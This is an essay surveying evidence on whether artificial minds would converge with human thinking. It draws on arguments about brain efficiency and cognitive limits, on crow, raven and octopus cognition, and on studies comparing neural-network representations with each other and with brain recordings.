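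Minsky also admits that his arguments may apply only to "relatively early stages of mental evolution", when beings are still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. Minds far beyond that stage may care about things we can't understand. But minds that compete for energy and matter are still concerned with survival and control, however clever they are, so his arguments could keep applying to them for as long as they compete.

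### Are brains close to the limits of physics?

Minsky predicts a handful of shared ideas. Jacob Cannell makes a much stronger claim in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). He argues that brains are already about as efficient as physics allows, so engineers who keep improving AI will end up with something like a brain. He expects the result to be "familiar and anthropomorphic".

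Much of Cannell's case is about memory. An ordinary chip stores data in one place and calculates in another, and moving data between them takes time and energy. Cannell wrote that a chip of 2022 could do about 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. The brain avoids this problem because its synapses, the connections between neurons, both store information and help to process it. Cannell expects future chips to combine storage and processing too. He also thinks that most advances in deep learning came from working around the memory problem or from rediscovering how brains work, on purpose or by accident.

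Chips have not yet become more brain-like in this way. By Nvidia's specifications, its B200 chip performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second and reads about 8 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory, or more than 500 operations per byte. AI has improved enormously on chips with this design, so its progress so far has not required brain-like hardware.

Energy use supports his argument better. A B200 uses about 1,000 watts and a brain about 20. If Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain is right, the brain performs about 11 times as many operations per unit of energy. But that estimate could easily be off by more than a factor of ten, which could erase the brain's lead.

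Whether the brain is near a physical limit depends on which limit is meant. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that the laws of physics allow far more efficient machines. It attributes to Cannell an estimate of about 6,000 electronvolts of energy for one eight-bit multiplication done in the brain's style, and puts the physical minimum for a digital version below 0.32, almost 19,000 times less. Cannell answered that he meant the limits of conventional computers, the only kind that people know how to build. This makes his claim easier to believe, but it also means the claim depends on engineers not inventing a more efficient kind.

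The most efficient design also depends on how much energy is available. In *Brain Efficiency*, his longer essay on the physics, Cannell explains that the brain is slow because running faster takes more energy. A brain that ran a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. No animal could eat enough to support that, but a data centre could easily supply it, and a firm that needed answers quickly might think the extra speed worth paying for.

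A bigger gap in the argument is that *Brain Efficiency* is about hardware and, as it acknowledges, doesn't directly address whether the brain's software is efficient. The same laptop can run a chess engine or a payroll system, so even if every future chip were laid out like a brain, the minds running on those chips might think in quite different ways. Cannell fills this gap partly by pointing out that AI will learn from human language and culture. That may well make AI human-like, but it would then be inheriting human ways of thinking rather than arriving at them independently.

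Cannell also made a forecast in 2022 that we can now check. Today's language models are transformers, which process many steps of a text in parallel during training. He thought it unlikely that transformers "in current form" would reach general intelligence, because they lacked recurrence, the loops that let a brain feed its own results back in and keep working on them. He expected that letting a model write notes and read them back would probably help but leave it highly constrained.

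Developers have since done almost exactly that. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, is a transformer that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Aenugu (2026) observes in *Mathematics for and by human cognition* that AI systems have now solved several open problems in mathematics. People disagree about what counts as general intelligence, but Cannell seems to have underestimated how much the notes would help transformers. He could reply that a model that reasons at length is no longer a transformer in its 2022 form. The feature that transformers had lacked is also one that brains have, which supports his general view.

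### Shortcuts as good use of limited thought

People take many mental shortcuts. A shopper who needs a kettle may buy the first decent one instead of comparing all forty in the shop. Resource rationality is the view that many of these habits are sensible ways to use limited computation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) sums it up as "optimality under constraints". In symbols, a resource-rational mind uses the strategy s that maximises

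E[U(s)] − C(s),

where the first term is the expected benefit of the strategy and the second is the cost of the thinking it requires. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) similarly treats the cost of thinking as part of what an agent is trying to optimise.

If comparing all forty kettles would take two hours and save $5, the shopper is right not to bother. A program that could compare them all in a second, for a fraction of a cent, should do so. So this shortcut would probably disappear in a digital mind, and we can ask whether other shortcuts would too.

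Some shortcuts look harder to get rid of. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) suggests that people and language models have similar biases because both take in information in sequence, without knowing what comes next. It argues that removing the bias exactly would take factorial time, which grows as fast as the number of ways to order the items. Twenty pieces of evidence can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and a computer that tried a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to try them all.

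But a digital mind might be able to reduce the bias enough without removing it exactly. It could read the evidence in a hundred random orders, returning to a saved copy of itself before each reading, and average its conclusions. A juror can't do this because they can't forget the prosecution's opening speech before hearing the evidence again. So a mind that can easily copy itself might avoid a bias that extra speed alone would not remove. Language models may also match people because they learned from human text.

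### Would a bigger working memory change how a mind thinks?

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and use at one time, and it holds only a few items. Aenugu argues that this limit is useful because it pushes people to pack small ideas into larger ones. Suppose a mind has to find one idea among N and can consider only C at a time. If it sorts the ideas into groups, and the groups into larger groups, it needs at most about

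C × log_C N

checks. For a million ideas in groups of ten, that is six levels of ten, or 60 checks instead of a million.

A mind that could consider 1,000 ideas at a time would need only two levels, but up to 2,000 checks. It would still do much better with groups than without them. If each check takes the same effort, groups of about three need the fewest checks, however large the mind's memory is. Much larger groups would work better on hardware that can check a thousand ideas at once. So digital minds would probably organise ideas in levels, as humans do, but the size of the groups would depend on the machine. All this assumes that someone has already sorted the ideas, which can take a lot of work.

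Aenugu worries that a mind with plenty of memory may never do the sorting. She notes that language models often write programs that repeat code where one general routine would do. She also cites a study in which GPT-2, an early language model, failed to come up with the idea of zero but quickly learned it from a few examples. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this result is a poor guide to what current models can do. Aenugu suggests that building human-like limits into machines could help them discover useful abstractions. If she is right, even developers free to choose any design might choose a small working memory because it works better.

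Other ideas may remain useful after the limits that produced them are gone. John Napier published logarithms in 1614 because he found long multiplications tedious and prone to error, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A computer that can do a billion multiplications a second does not need logarithms to multiply, but it may still use them to work out how long an investment takes to double.

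Aenugu proposes that a new idea is worth looking for when finding it and using it to solve the problem would take less effort in total than solving the problem the old way. If a machine could do everything with a thousandth of the effort humans need, both sides of this comparison would shrink by the same factor, so the decision wouldn't change. A mind that is simply faster than ours would therefore have the same reasons to invent the same ideas. A machine is more likely to depart from the human pattern if the effort falls much further for some tasks than for others.

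### When some costs fall further than others

For digital minds, the limits on copying and communication loosen more than any others. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that human intelligence is the way it is because people have limited time and computation and cannot transfer the contents of one brain to another. He expects AI systems without these limits to have a different kind of intelligence.

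People had to learn quickly, for example, because anyone who had to see thousands of tigers before recognising one would have been killed. If a tiger destroys a robot, another robot can load what the first one learned. Developers can also give a machine far more experience than a person could ever have. Griffiths calculates that someone would have to talk without stopping for over 5,000 years to say as many words as GPT-3 was trained on.

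Teaching and language partly make up for our inability to copy knowledge directly. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes AI agents that exchange their internal states instead of text, sometimes even when their designs differ. Such agents would have less need for words, and perhaps for the neat concepts that fit into words. Although Cannell argues that AI will be brain-like, he expects the shortage of computer memory to push developers towards running many agents that share most of their skills and memories, which no human society has ever had.

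Griffiths disagrees with Minsky most directly about subgoals. He says that with enough computation, a mind could plan all the way to its final goal without them. In his example, the Rubik's Cube, the fastest human solvers take about 50 moves and work through stages, such as completing one side. Computer calculations show that no position needs more than 20 moves, and Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table, with little structure.

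But the cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and a table with one byte for each would fill 43 million terabytes. Practical solving programs usually work in stages too, first getting the cube into a smaller family of positions. These subgoals aren't ones a person would naturally choose.

The same is likely to be true of harder problems, because the number of possible plans grows so fast. If each step offers ten options, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. More computing power therefore does little to remove the need for subgoals, whereas the ability to copy removes much of the need for teaching. This suggests that unconstrained minds may well come to plan in stages and organise ideas in levels, as humans do, but are unlikely to learn mainly from a teacher's words.

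Learning from a few examples is somewhere in between. Griffiths points out that data is scarce in some fields, such as particle physics, and that software often has to adapt quickly to a new user. Copying a program doesn't help much in these cases. A thousand copies trained on the same three particle collisions have no more data than one copy, so they would have to learn as much as possible from those collisions, as a human physicist would.

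## Has evolution produced similar intelligence more than once?

Crows and octopuses are reasonable substitutes for Minsky's aliens, which nobody can examine. The ancestors of birds and mammals diverged about 320 million years ago, and those of octopuses and mammals almost 550 million years ago. None of these animals learned to think from human writing, and nobody bred them for intelligence, so any similarity between how they and people solve problems did not come from human influence.

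Crows and people might think alike in some ways because they inherited those traits from a common ancestor. Inheritance and convergence can also be mixed, as they are in the wings of birds and bats. The two groups evolved flight separately, but their wings both developed from forelimbs inherited from the same four-legged ancestor. A similarity between a crow's mind and a person's counts as convergence only to the extent that their common ancestor lacked it.

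### What crows and ravens can do

*The Mentality of Crows* (Emery and Clayton, 2004) reviewed evidence that the crow family, which includes ravens and jays, rivals the apes in intelligence. Western scrub jays, for example, hide food and come back for it later. They went for food that rots if they came back soon, and for food that keeps if they came back late. When jays that had hidden crickets and peanuts learned that crickets rot faster than expected, they switched to the peanuts.

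In another experiment, jays hid food alone or while another jay watched, and later returned to it alone. Jays that had once stolen from others moved their food to new places, but only if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays that had never stolen left their food where it was. Emery and Clayton infer that the former thieves used their own experience to predict what a thief would do. They conclude that crows and apes share the mental tools of causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and planning, and call this "divergent brain evolution with convergent mental evolution".

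Jays evolved to hide food, so their planning may be a narrow instinct. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath therefore gave five ravens two tasks that ravens don't face in the wild. In one, the ravens used a stone to open a box of food. In the other, they traded a bottle cap to a person for food. After training, each raven chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones, then usually had to wait for a chance to use the object. In some tests, the tray also held a smaller treat that the raven could take at once.

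| Test, in the order the ravens took it | Wait | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treat on the tray | 15 minutes | 89% | 99% |
| Treat on the tray | 15 minutes | 74% | 73% |
| No treat on the tray | 17 hours | 94% | 100% |
| Treat on the tray | None | 100% | 100% |

Random choices would have been right 20% to 25% of the time. (One raven found a way to open the box without the stone, so the researchers dropped her from the remaining tool tests.) Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens plan about as well as apes. They also argue that the ravens took time into account, because they gave up the treat more often when the better reward would come sooner. But that test came last, so extra practice may explain some of the improvement.

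A more serious objection comes from Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, who simulated the raven study and a similar one on apes with a model that can't imagine the future at all. When one thing leads to another, the model moves the value w of the first thing towards the value of the second:

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w).

Here u′ is the inborn value of the second thing, w′ is any value it has gained through learning, and α sets the speed of learning. The model updates the value of each action in a similar way. Suppose food is worth 10 and α is 0.1. The first trade raises a bottle cap's value from 0 to 1, and the second raises it to 1.9. The ravens had 35 training trades, which would raise it to about 9.7. A bird that learned this way would pick the cap because it had come to like caps, without thinking about a trade the next day.

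The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies, though Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out this explanation. Most animals can learn in this way, so the common ancestor of ravens and apes probably could too. If the ravens and apes used only this kind of learning, their matching scores are better evidence of inheritance than of convergence.

Some of birds' scores on intelligence tests may partly reflect how comfortable they are with the experimenter. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight young ravens, one of which soon stopped cooperating, 15 tasks adapted from a set designed for apes. The ravens matched chimpanzees and orangutans at comparing quantities and reading an experimenter's intentions. They did slightly worse on tasks involving causes and communication, and clearly worse at keeping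 track of food hidden under cups. Parrots, which have done well in other research, scored no better than chance on a similar set. Pika and colleagues suggest that their ravens may have benefited from working with the two people who had raised them.

Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, put food inside a clear tube, so that a bird had to go round to an open end instead of pecking at the food through the wall. Five ravens got this right every time, as chimpanzees do. Ten jackdaws scored 97% and ten New Caledonian crows 92%, compared with 94% for gorillas. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (2018) reported that cats do just as well, which makes the birds' results less impressive.

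The closest match between separately evolved minds may be a limit on working memory. Balakhonov and Rose (2017) found in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* that carrion crows could hold about four items in working memory, much like monkeys, though they tested only two crows. Simple reward learning doesn't obviously explain why the limits are similar. A small working memory may be useful, as Aenugu suggests, or brains made of neurons may struggle to hold more.

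### Similar circuits built in different ways

Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, and for the first half of the twentieth century anatomists took this as a sign that birds acted mostly on reflex. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), Harvey Karten changed this view in the 1960s when he traced the wiring of the bird clusters and found circuits resembling those in the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that in embryos the two structures grow from different regions, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

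In 2025 the journal *Science* published studies that combined the two approaches. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, another combines them, and a third sends the result to the rest of the brain. The researchers injected chick embryos at several ages with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons. In the main bird circuit, the receiving neurons form first, whereas in mice other groups form before them. The bird and mouse circuits also grow from different parts of the embryo. One of the researchers, quoted in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

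Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared the cells in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. Birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged outside the hippocampal regions. "You can build the same circuits from different cell types," Zaremba told Quanta Magazine. The magazine also describes a third study, which found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that guides the growth of these regions. So the circuits seem to be convergent, much as wings are, but with some parts inherited from a common ancestor.

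This is good evidence that evolution can produce similar wiring twice. I think it is weaker evidence about intelligence, because geckos have the circuit too, so something else must make crows more intelligent. Researchers also still disagree about which forebrain regions correspond across species, as *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) notes.

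Birds also complicate Cannell's argument that efficient AI will end up with something like a brain. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Pika and colleagues cite a finding that songbirds and parrots have twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, but that explains only a factor of two in a fortyfold difference in brain weight. The comparison is rough, because a chimpanzee's brain also has a much larger body to control. Still, an engineer who wanted to copy nature's efficiency might do better to start with a crow's brain than a human one.

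### The octopus

Octopuses are a harder test because much less of their brain could have come from an ancestor we share. An octopus has around 500 million neurons, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025), and most are in its arms. Each arm has its own nerve cord, and *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022) discusses a suggestion that the network joining these cords is a second brain. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, add that a severed arm keeps exploring in complex ways, and that the movement regions of the central brain have no body map like the one in mammals.

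Yet octopuses behave in ways that people would call clever. *On the importance of integrating comparative anatomy and One Health perspectives* (2021) reports that they can learn to get through a maze, unscrew a jar for a reward and recognise their keepers. They also carry shells around as shields. Their lives are fairly short and mostly solitary, which fits poorly with theories that intelligence evolves to manage complicated relationships or needs a long childhood. *Pull or Push?* (2016), a study of octopuses solving a puzzle, instead suggests that their intelligence evolved in response to varied food, large hunting grounds and changeable surroundings near the shore.

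Learning, memory and flexible problem-solving recur in octopuses, but central control, brain layout and social life do not. An octopus is also less clearly a single agent than a crow, because its arms can do so much without the central brain.

*NSF Workshop Report* (2025) warns that tests designed for land vertebrates are difficult to adapt for octopuses, so an octopus's failure on one may mean very little. Barton and Barrett object more broadly that researchers look for human abilities in other animals and then count each success as convergence. For example, people ask whether crows are "feathered apes", but not whether humans resemble octopuses. Studies that probed AlphaZero for human concepts had the same weakness. Barton and Barrett also doubt that similar behaviour reflects similar thinking. Octopuses do open jars, but this objection means that we know more about convergence in what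 animals achieve than in how they think.

### Would evolution do it again?

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the seas of some 500 million years ago and letting it run again. He thought chance would lead evolution to a different outcome, with each accident closing off some later paths and opening others. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (2026) quotes his doubt that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* (2026) summarises his argument that life on Earth offers a finite set of niches, each posing problems with a finite number of engineering solutions.

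Octopuses and mammals evolved camera-like eyes separately, which supports Conway Morris's view. Sea urchins are an example in favour of Gould's. *What are the principles that govern life?* (2020) explains that before a mass extinction about 250 million years ago, their relatives had between one and eight columns of a certain kind of plate. The one or two species that survived had two columns, as has every sea urchin since. Nobody knows whether two columns worked better or the survivors were lucky.

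Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale, and one such experiment produced both a result that recurred in every population and one that depended on history. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of a gut bacterium in identical flasks. All twelve evolved to grow faster, but only one evolved the ability to feed on the citrate in its flask, after more than 30,000 generations. When Lenski's group restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later, apparently because an earlier mutation had made it more likely.

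Even a long laboratory experiment covers very little evolutionary time. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (2015) cautions that populations may converge on a nearby solution over a short time without ever reaching the best one. Many biologists now take a middle view, described in *Convergent TP53 loss and evolvability in cancer* (2023), that how far evolution repeats itself depends on the starting point and the environment. On that view it's a mistake to ask whether "intelligence" as a whole would recur, because problem-solving could evolve often, like the faster growth, and language only rarely, like the ability to use citrate.

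### The only species with language

Only humans have evolved full language and cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what earlier ones learned. Other animals have some of the ingredients. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), crows learned to produce nested sequences of brackets, such as {( )}, about as well as children aged three to four. This kind of nesting is important in human grammar. Emery and Clayton mention that New Caledonian crows may have gradually improved their leaf tools over time.

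Other animals may lack social abilities that human intelligence depends on. In an earlier study that Pika and colleagues describe, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems but much better on social ones, such as learning from a demonstration. If human intelligence depends mainly on an unusual talent for sharing knowledge, then crows and octopuses provide evidence about the abilities that talent builds on, but little about the talent itself.

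We also can't treat our own existence as ordinary evidence of how likely human-level intelligence is to evolve on a planet with animals. Anyone who asks about that chance must live on a planet where such intelligence evolved. If the universe has enough planets, someone will be there to ask even if the chance is only one in a billion. We therefore learn almost nothing about the chance from the fact that human-level intelligence evolved here. Some philosophers disagree, and think our existence favours theories on which observers are common. We can treat the evolution of clever crows as ordinary evidence, because people could have existed on an Earth without them.

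The lack of a second case is also weak evidence. Suppose a species with language appears on average once every 100 million years. Ours is about 300,000 years old, so the chance that another would have appeared since is about 0.3%. Animals existed for over 500 million years before us without leaving any sign of a civilisation, which is stronger evidence. But the first species with language will always find that it had no predecessors, so even this long wait is hard to interpret.

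### How much carries over to machines?

A crow and an octopus are much more like each other than either is like a computer. Both are made of cells, have to eat, and descend from animals that survived long enough to breed. A trait that every clever animal shares could come from any of these facts instead of from the problems that minds have to solve. Fear of injury is an obvious example, since natural selection favours it in anything with a body that can be damaged. The four-item limit on working memory might be another.

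If an AI system has to navigate, remember where things are and act in changing surroundings, the animal evidence gives some reason to expect it to develop memory and flexible problem-solving. There is much less reason to expect it to be organized like a human brain, since even birds have these abilities without that layout. There is hardly any reason to expect language to arise in machines that people haven't taught, though machines that can copy what they know to each other may not need it.

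Lind's model of animal learning resembles the reinforcement learning behind programs such as AlphaGo, partly because researchers borrowed some of the ideas behind reinforcement learning from the psychology of animal learning. In this case, the likeness came partly through the designers instead of the training data.

Bodies may matter too. Barton and Barrett describe babies who watch someone move a toy but keep looking for it in its old hiding place. When researchers attach weights to their arms, the babies look in the right place. Barton and Barrett take this as a sign that a baby's knowledge isn't stored in the brain alone. If they are right, a machine with no body could match an animal's abilities through a quite different kind of thinking.

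Niklas Kempynck, who led the study of shared DNA, told Quanta Magazine that he would like to see someone build AI "from a bird perspective". If a network laid out like a crow's brain solved new problems in the same way as one laid out like a mammal's, and neither had learned from people, it would be hard to attribute the similarity to cells, hunger or a common ancestor.

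## Do artificial networks and brains form the same internal representations?

Researchers can already compare existing networks with brains. A person and a network may both recognise a dog but do it in quite different ways, so researchers compare their representations, the internal activity that stands for the dog. This is difficult because a brain and a network have no parts in common, so there is no obvious way to match a particular neuron with a particular unit of the network.

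### Comparing systems that share no parts

The usual solution is to compare relationships between responses. Researchers show both systems the same items, measure how much each system's response differs between the two items in every pair, and check whether the two sets of measurements agree.

Suppose system A has two units and system B has three. A cat, a dog and a bus produce the activity (0, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 4) in A, and (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (4, 4, 2) in B. We can't compare A's lists with B's directly because they have different lengths, but we can compare the distances between the animals and the bus within each system. The table adds a system C, which sorts things mainly by colour. The cat and the bus are both orange.

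| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Dog and bus | 4.2 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Cat and bus | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

A and B rank the three pairs in the same order, and C ranks them differently. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, turns this into a score:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two systems. A and B score 1. For A and C the ranks differ by 1, 1 and 2, so the score is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. A perfect score isn't impressive with only three items, since two unrelated systems would rank three pairs identically one time in six. Real studies use many more items, and 1,024 items make 523,776 pairs.

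Much of the recent work on AI models uses a different score, based on nearest neighbours. For each item i, let N_A(i) be the k items closest to it in system A, and N_B(i) the k items closest to it in B. The score is the average, over all n items, of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

which is the share of neighbours that the two systems have in common. With k = 1, A and B again score 1. A and C agree only that the dog's nearest neighbour is the cat, so they score 1/3. Unrelated systems would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 1/2 here but only about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

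This score has two main weaknesses. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the score doesn't reflect how far away the neighbours are, so moving the bus a thousand times further off in B would not change it. The score also depends on what else is in the collection. If the cat is the only other animal, it will be the dog's neighbour in any system that can tell animals from vehicles.

To compare networks with brains, researchers often train a simple formula to predict recorded brain activity from a network's units, then test it on new items. Like the probes that found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, this method can show that the network contains the relevant information, but not that the brain and the network use it in the same way.

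### Do AI models agree with each other?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and a caption are like two shadows of the same event, so networks that learn enough from either photographs or captions should form similar models of the world.

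"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image networks with different designs, data and training goals. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weaker networks varied more. The paper also compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the image networks' arrangement of the pictures.

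"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" explains why different networks form similar representations in a way that resembles Minsky's argument that simple searches keep finding the same ideas. The paper argues that fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, that a larger network is more likely to find the best of them, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also proved a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to judge whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity it gives them will approach, apart from a constant,

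log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If keys and doors each turn up in 10% of moments and both turn up in 5%, the value is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. A network trained on pictures and one trained on words would both arrive at 1.6, provided that every event has exactly one picture and one description. In reality a caption can fit many photographs, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech.

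The match between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

### How much of the agreement comes from the measure?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large networks can appear more similar just because they are large. Several popular similarity scores, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), rise with the number of units in a layer even when the two networks are unrelated. Having more layers also raises the reported score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 12 layers in each network, there are 144 chances of a lucky match, and with 48 there are 2,304.

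To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with the right pictures, and recalculated the score many times. They chose a threshold τ that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded, treated it as zero, and rescaled the real score s to

(s − τ) / (1 − τ).

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35, for example, shrinks to about 0.08.

They applied the correction to 204 pairings of a language model with an image network. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA match with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the match no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour score still correlated with ability, at about 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the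 Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly argues that networks converge in structure more than in geometry.

Even the agreement about neighbours seems rough. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more items. An image network and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures and captions, but 0.8% among 15 million. That is still far above chance, which would give about one in 1.5 million, but identical representations would share all their neighbours however large the collection was. Two image networks, or two language models, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections.

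In a small collection, both kinds of model might place a car nearest to the only other car. In a large one, the image network may place it nearest to a car in the same pose, and the language model nearest to a caption about the same make, so the two disagree even though both choices are sensible. Koepke and colleagues note that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so the agreement that remained after Gröger's correction was also agreement about broad categories. When they counted the nearest 1% as neighbours in larger collections, agreement held steady.

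They also tested 55 language models, including many newer ones. Among the strongest models, those that scored better on tests of reasoning and general knowledge no longer matched vision more closely, though the old trend partly continued on simpler tests of text prediction. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail explains only part of the gap.

So AI models that learn from the same kind of data agree in some detail, and models that learn from different kinds agree on broad categories, for example by representing cats as more like dogs than like buses. But *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the Platonic hypothesis predicts a growing match between models and brains only if brains also share the representation that the models are approaching. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) likewise treats the match with brains as a further prediction,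 to be tested against recordings of electrical activity from the scalp.

### Image networks and the monkey brain

About a decade ago, the evidence that artificial networks form the same representations as brains looked very strong. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes how Yamins and colleagues trained a network to name the objects in photographs and compared it with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects. The network's units responded to images much as the neurons did. They even matched the neurons better than a network trained specifically to predict neural activity. The first network had not been trained on any brain data, so the task itself seemed to push it towards the brain's solution.

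For some years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the neurons' activity better. The trend reversed at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At that point, the best networks accounted for roughly half of the variation in the neurons' activity. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) had already reported that more accurate networks were becoming worse models of this part of the brain.

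Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks on another set of monkey recordings. Of these networks, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. But EVA-02, a superhuman network from 2023, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

They also asked people to mark the parts of each photograph that helped to identify the object, and worked out which parts most affected each network's answer. The network that best matched people captured about half of the variation in their marks. More accurate networks captured less, because they relied more on things like background textures and even watermarks. But as networks had become more accurate, their mistakes in naming objects had become more like people's, so networks can behave like people while using different methods to identify objects.

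These results count against Cannell's expectation that progress in AI will keep rediscovering how brains work. But part of the difference may come from the task. Networks that label photographs from the internet can use watermarks, which a robot reaching for a cup will never see. Networks that have to act in the world might therefore stay closer to animal vision. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the parts of a picture that people had marked, the match with monkey neurons improved too. These networks can evidently match the neurons more closely, but ordinary training no longer leads them to do so.

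A high score wouldn't settle the question either. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) warns that larger networks may predict neural activity better even as their methods move further from the brain's. It calls for stricter tests, including experiments that change part of a system and check whether the effects are those we would expect if the likeness were real.

### Navigation without human data

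Networks that learn to navigate look like a cleaner test, because they don't need photographs or text. Rats and other mammals have "grid cells", neurons that become active whenever the animal reaches one of many places arranged in a regular triangular pattern. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere trained networks to track their position in a simulated space using only speed and direction. Some units developed grid-like activity patterns that nobody had designed.

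In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained many more networks of this kind and found that they often learned to track position without developing grids. Whether grids appeared depended on details of the set-up, especially how the researchers encoded position in the answers the networks had to learn. So the apparent convergence between these networks and the brain may have come partly from choices made by people who already knew what grid cells looked like.

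### Language models and the brain's language areas

People process language mainly in a set of regions on the left side of the brain. Damage confined to these regions can take away someone's language but leave their ability to do mathematics and understand other people's thoughts. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) reports that the activity inside a language model can be used to predict how these regions respond to a wide range of text, though the correspondence isn't one-to-one.

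*Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022) found that training four models to summarise books improved their match with the brain, but three of the four got no better at predicting text. If models were converging on the brain, we might expect the match and text prediction to improve together, so this result was an early exception.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) examined this in much more detail in *From Language to Cognition*. They compared eight models of different sizes, each saved at 34 points during training, with five sets of brain recordings. They fitted a formula to predict brain activity from a model's activity, and tested it on stories or topics that weren't used to fit it. They then scaled the result by how well recordings from other people predicted the same person's brain activity.

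The models' match to the brain rose sharply at first, peaked after about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and stayed flat for the rest of the 300 billion. It rose as the models' command of grammar grew, but did not rise further as their knowledge of the world and their reasoning continued to improve. When AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the same number of units in every model, larger models were not reliably more brain-like than small ones.

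The models' predictions also became less closely related to human reading speed as the models became better than people at guessing the next word. Early in training, the models tended to give lower probabilities to the words that 180 volunteers had read more slowly.

AlKhamissi and colleagues describe this as models outgrowing the brain's language network. The reading times fit that description, but the match with brain recordings may have stayed flat simply because the language regions mostly deal with grammar. Once a model has mastered grammar, further learning would then do little to make it resemble those regions more closely. What it learns later might still resemble activity in the regions that people use for reasoning, which AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest studying next.

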